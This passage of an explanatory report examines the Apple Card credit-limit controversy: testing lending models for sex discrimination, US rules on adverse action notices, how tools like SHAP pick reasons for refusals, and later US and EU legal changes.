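All three studies needed to know or guess borrowers' sex, but American lenders usually cannot ask about it except for mortgages. Kelley and colleagues argue that lenders should at least be able to collect this information to measure discrimination, and should be more accountable in return. The Center for Financial Inclusion, in *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches*, cites research showing that leaving sex out can make discrimination harder to detect. A bank that doesn't know which customers are women cannot easily check whether women repay more often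 than its model predicts.

The main objection to collecting data on applicants' sex is that a bank might leak or misuse them. Applicants might also reasonably doubt a lender that asks for their sex and promises to ignore it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) lists safeguards such as assigning oversight to a separate team, assessing privacy risks and letting people decide whether to share the information. Letting people decline could make the test less reliable, because those who decline may differ from those who answer.

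Collecting data also doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes how American lenders have tried to reduce discrimination by their models, and it ties those efforts to specific features of fair-lending regulation. Now that the 2026 federal rule has removed the effects test, lenders have less legal reason to look for unintended harm.

Using sex in the decision itself is more controversial. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), published during the Apple Card dispute, described early results from a study, funded by the UN Foundation and the World Bank, in which separate models for women and men gave most of the women more credit. Supporters of this approach think a lender treats people fairly when it judges their risk as accurately as it can.

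In the invented example, a model that was given each applicant's sex would raise every woman's limit to $10,000 and cut every man's to $8,000. The limits would then fit each group's average risk. But a man would get $2,000 less than a woman with the same credit file because of his sex, even though 940 of the 1,000 men would have repaid. This is disparate treatment, which federal law still forbids.

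More accurate predictions would not always help the groups the law was written to protect. Coots and colleagues found that the platform's inputs led their model to understate the default risk of Black borrowers. When they added race and sex, estimated approvals of Black applicants fell by 3 percentage points and Black borrowers' average interest rate rose by 0.8 points. Women could lose in the same way wherever they default more often than men with similar files. Allowing lenders to use protected characteristics whenever they improve predictions would therefore be a risky way to help women.

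Some methods use data on sex to build a model but not to judge applicants. For example, a lender can add more women to the records from which the model learns, or remove some of the men. In Ovchinnikov's example, the model would then accept anyone with three years of experience. More women who could repay would get loans, but so would some men who could not, and the lender would bear the loss.

Kelley and colleagues also tried having a model guess each applicant's sex from other data and use the guess in the decision. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and discrimination fell by almost 70%. That accuracy is less impressive if most applicants are men. Ovchinnikov puts men at about 80% of past borrowers worldwide, and guessing "man" every time in such a group would be right 80% of the time. A US lender that based decisions on guessed sex would probably be committing a disguised form of disparate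 treatment. Coots and colleagues mention a safer option, finding new inputs that explain why women default less, but they do not know what those inputs would be.

The case for collecting data on applicants' sex to test models is stronger than the case for using it in lending decisions, because a test does not change anyone's credit terms. A lender can run a rough test without asking applicants their sex, by inferring it from their first names as Coots and colleagues did. Goldman Sachs could try this on its roughly seven years of Apple Card repayment data, but no such comparison is public.

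## Explaining credit limits to customers

Goldman Sachs was able to explain its decisions on the people who complained to DFS, but it had not itself given those customers the reasons. Whether the law required it to do so depends on what each customer had asked for.

DFS partly blamed the rushed launch. The bank was under pressure to have the card ready by a particular date, and it seemed unprepared for people to be surprised by a complex model's almost instant decisions.

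### When a lender must give reasons

An adverse action notice is the statement of reasons that US law requires a lender to give when it refuses credit or makes certain other unfavorable decisions. Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send one, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The notice must either state specific reasons or tell applicants that they can request them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones and accurately describe what the lender considered. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach its qualifying score, so the "It's just your credit score" that Jamie Heinemeier Hansson heard would almost certainly not have been enough in a notice.

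The definition of adverse action, which the CFPB also publishes, covers more than outright refusals.

| What happens | Must the lender give reasons? |
|---|---|
| The bank refuses the card | Yes |
| An applicant names no amount and accepts a low limit | No |
| An applicant asks for $20,000 and accepts an offer of $5,000 | No |
| An applicant asks for $20,000 and turns down an offer of $5,000 | Yes |
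| A cardholder applies for a higher limit and the bank refuses | Yes |

Apple Card applicants saw their terms before accepting them. Those who accepted a disappointing limit and had not requested a particular amount had not legally been refused anything, so the bank was not required to give them reasons.

DFS wrote that the law requires lenders to explain their decisions only when they deny credit. A lender doesn't have to explain a low limit to a new customer it approved, but it must also explain why it turned down a cardholder's application for an increase or made certain unfavorable changes to an existing account.

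The bank's six-month wait for increases may have weakened this right. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a request counts as an application only if the customer follows the lender's procedures, which include its actual practices as well as its stated policy. Goldman Sachs could therefore have argued that a request in the first six months was not an application, and that the bank could refuse it without a notice. DFS did not discuss this point.

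### How a lender finds the reasons

Regulation B lets lenders choose how to select the reasons they give an applicant, but describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

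In an invented example, a lender scores people on four factors and approves anyone with at least 500 points. One woman gets 420.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 60 | 110 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of available credit in use | 90 | 125 | 35 | 140 | 50 |
| Income | 120 | 130 | 10 | 135 | 15 |
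| Payment record | 150 | 140 | −10 | 135 | −15 |
| Total | 420 | 505 | 85 | 490 | 70 |

She lost the most points on the length of her credit history when compared with applicants who barely passed, but her main problem is how much of her available credit she uses when compared with all applicants. Her payment record is better than average in both comparisons, so it doesn't belong in the notice. Both comparisons are lawful, but they could lead her to act differently, because she can pay down a card balance in a few months but can only wait for her credit history to get longer.

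The points in this example simply add up. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input often depends on the others, so the lender also needs a way to divide their joint effect. A common solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. The lender starts with a reference applicant, swaps in the refused applicant's details one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change each detail makes.

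Suppose the reference applicant has a long borrowing record, low card balances and a 4% predicted risk of default. A short record alone would raise the risk to 6%, high balances alone would raise it to 5%, and both together would raise it to 11%. The refused applicant has both, so the increase of 7 percentage points has to be divided between them. Swapping in the short record first assigns 2 points to the record and 5 to the balances. Swapping in the balances first assigns 1 point to the balances and 6 to the record. On average the record gets 4 points and the balances get 3, so the record is the leading reason for the refusal. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many orders to try, so lenders use software such as SHAP to approximate the averages.

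The choice of reference applicants still matters with these methods. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested its effect on simulated credit files for which they knew the true risk. They compared refused applicants first with a broad group who had narrowly passed, then with only the members of that group whom the model treated as most similar to each refused applicant. The leading reason for refusal changed in 32% of cases. Errors in the model mattered much less, since the model and the true risk gave the same leading reason 93% of the time.

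In one case, chosen because the change was so large, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available card credit. When she was compared with the broad group, only about half of whom had paid late, her late payment was by far the largest factor. When she was compared with the more similar applicants, who had all paid late but used only 27% of their credit on average, the largest factor was her card debt. Her file and the model were the same both times, so even an accurate list of reasons depends partly on the choice of comparison group, which the customer never sees.

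### Testing the explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess (2023), working with the nonprofit research organization FinRegLab, tested whether such software picks out the right inputs in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They compared tools from five companies with four open-source ones. They drew 3,000 credit card applicants from real credit bureau records, all with a predicted default risk above 10%, which they treated as a refusal. Each tool had to name four inputs that drove each refusal.

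The researchers had no list of true reasons to check the answers against, so they used two indirect tests. First, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If the model would have accepted many of them, the tool had missed something important. Second, they improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The table gives average results for the complex models.

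| How the tool chose the four inputs | Lookalikes the model would accept | Refused applicants approved after the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk most | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME fits a simple model to approximate how a complex model behaves near a single applicant. It did little better than random choice on complex models, though much better on a simple one. Small choices in how SHAP was used also mattered. Tools that ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction did worse than tools that counted only increases in risk. A lender could therefore use reputable software and still give applicants poor reasons.

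The good tools often identified somewhat different inputs for the same person. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

Even with the best tool, improving the four inputs got only 15% of refused applicants approved. Many applicants were far from the threshold, and a complex model spreads its weight over hundreds of inputs. The researchers also asked companies to find each person a realistic path to approval within a year. For complex models, changing a few inputs was often not enough unless the changes were impractically large.

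The study did not test the last step in writing a notice, in which the lender turns technical inputs into phrases a customer can understand, because the credit bureau had required the researchers to mask some of the input descriptions. The researchers' models were also less refined than those lenders use.

It may be impossible to judge an explanation with a single test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the named inputs and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes them and checks whether the result changes. If either of two negative items in a credit file would be enough for a refusal, a notice that names only one of them passes the first test and fails the second. The researchers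 also examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to give, and concluded that the rules and purposes of adverse action notices justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open.

### What the reasons leave out

A customer may still learn very little from an accurate notice. A lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short.

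*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) says these notices can reveal discrimination, let people correct errors, and show them how to qualify in future. They are probably most useful for correcting errors, since someone who has never missed a payment knows what to dispute when a notice lists "missed payments". DFS cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission report, which found that 5% of consumers had credit report errors serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

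A lender could show people how to qualify by telling them what would have changed the result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. This may be true, but the applicant cannot change their age. Advice to cancel some credit cards would be more practical.

Notices are least useful for revealing discrimination, because sex cannot appear among the reasons if the model does not use it as an input. With the earlier hypothetical model that overstated women's risk, every woman could have received an accurate list of reasons and a limit $1,000 too low.

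Explanation tools are also of limited use for fixing an unfair model. Blattner and Spiess found that removing the few inputs that contributed most to disparities between groups did little to improve fairness and made the predictions much less accurate. Automated methods that took fairness into account while building the model worked better.

### What Goldman Sachs changed

The bank ended the six-month wait soon after the complaints. DFS took this as proof that the bank had always been able to review limits sooner. The change may also have strengthened customers' right to an explanation, since a new cardholder could now request an increase immediately and receive a notice if the bank refused.

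Apple added a page to its website on how the bank assesses applications. It listed data such as TransUnion credit reports, disposable income and utility payment histories, and advised people to build a credit history, pay more than the minimum on their debts and avoid applying for many cards in a short time. This is sensible general advice, but Jamie Heinemeier Hansson could not have learned from it why her limit was low.

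In June 2020, Apple and the bank launched Path to Apple Card, a program for people the bank had refused. Those invited received individual steps, such as paying off overdue balances or reducing card debt, and the bank would approve them if they completed these satisfactorily. This is more useful than a list of reasons because customers know what they must do to be approved. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000. DFS reported that nearly a third of applicants were on track for approval in the following weeks.

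The 5,000 approvals are about 7% of those enrolled, but even the earliest participants were only nearing the end of the program, so this is not a final success rate. DFS gave no figures for similar people who did not take part, some of whom would have improved their credit anyway. The program also did nothing for cardholders who thought their limit was too low, the complaint that had started the controversy.

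### Should customers with low limits get reasons too?

Lenders could send reasons to approved customers who ask about a low limit, much as they already do for people they refuse. Some customers would find mistakes, including ones they had made themselves. A woman who had entered only her own pay on the Apple Card application could have learned that her income was holding her limit down, and asked the bank to consider her husband's as well. DFS also argues that openness about credit terms supports trust. A list of factors would have given the Hanssons specific reasons to contest, even if it might not have satisfied them.

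The objection that explanations reveal trade secrets is weak, because four broad factors per customer reveal little about a lender's model, and lenders already disclose them to everyone they refuse. A rival who collected thousands of notices might learn something. Blattner and Spiess note that lenders can use broad, standard phrases partly to protect competitively sensitive information.

Customers might also game the system. For example, someone who learns that high card balances are the problem could move the debt to a personal loan, which would improve one input without reducing their total debt. This risk is a better reason to withhold exact formulas and thresholds than to withhold the main factors.

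The cost of explaining credit limits is harder to judge. A lender that explains refusals already has the necessary software, but explaining low limits would bring more questions and appeals, and a lender with millions of card applicants might need many more staff to handle them.

Finally, a plausible list of reasons could reassure people about an unfair model. That risk is a reason to test models as well as explaining their decisions to customers. Overall, the case for giving reasons to customers who ask seems stronger than the case against.

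### The law since 2022

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the notice rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of methods that only approximate how a model works. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that choosing a reason from the official sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and one of the principal ones. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

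Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the law and Regulation B, not from the circulars. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe the factors actually scored, and a lender may not omit a principal factor even if it would puzzle the applicant. The rule has no exception for complex models. The practical loss is probably modest, since the 2022 circular did not include guidance on how to check the accuracy of explanations.

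European law now requires more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes its ruling of 27 February 2025 in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment. The court held that the company must explain which of the customer's personal data it used and how, clearly enough for the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The court said that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and suggested that a company might explain how much different data would have changed the result.

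The court also ruled that a company seeking to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling does not apply to the Apple Card in the United States. It also concerned a refusal, so it does not settle whether a European customer who gets a card with a disappointing limit has the same right to an explanation.
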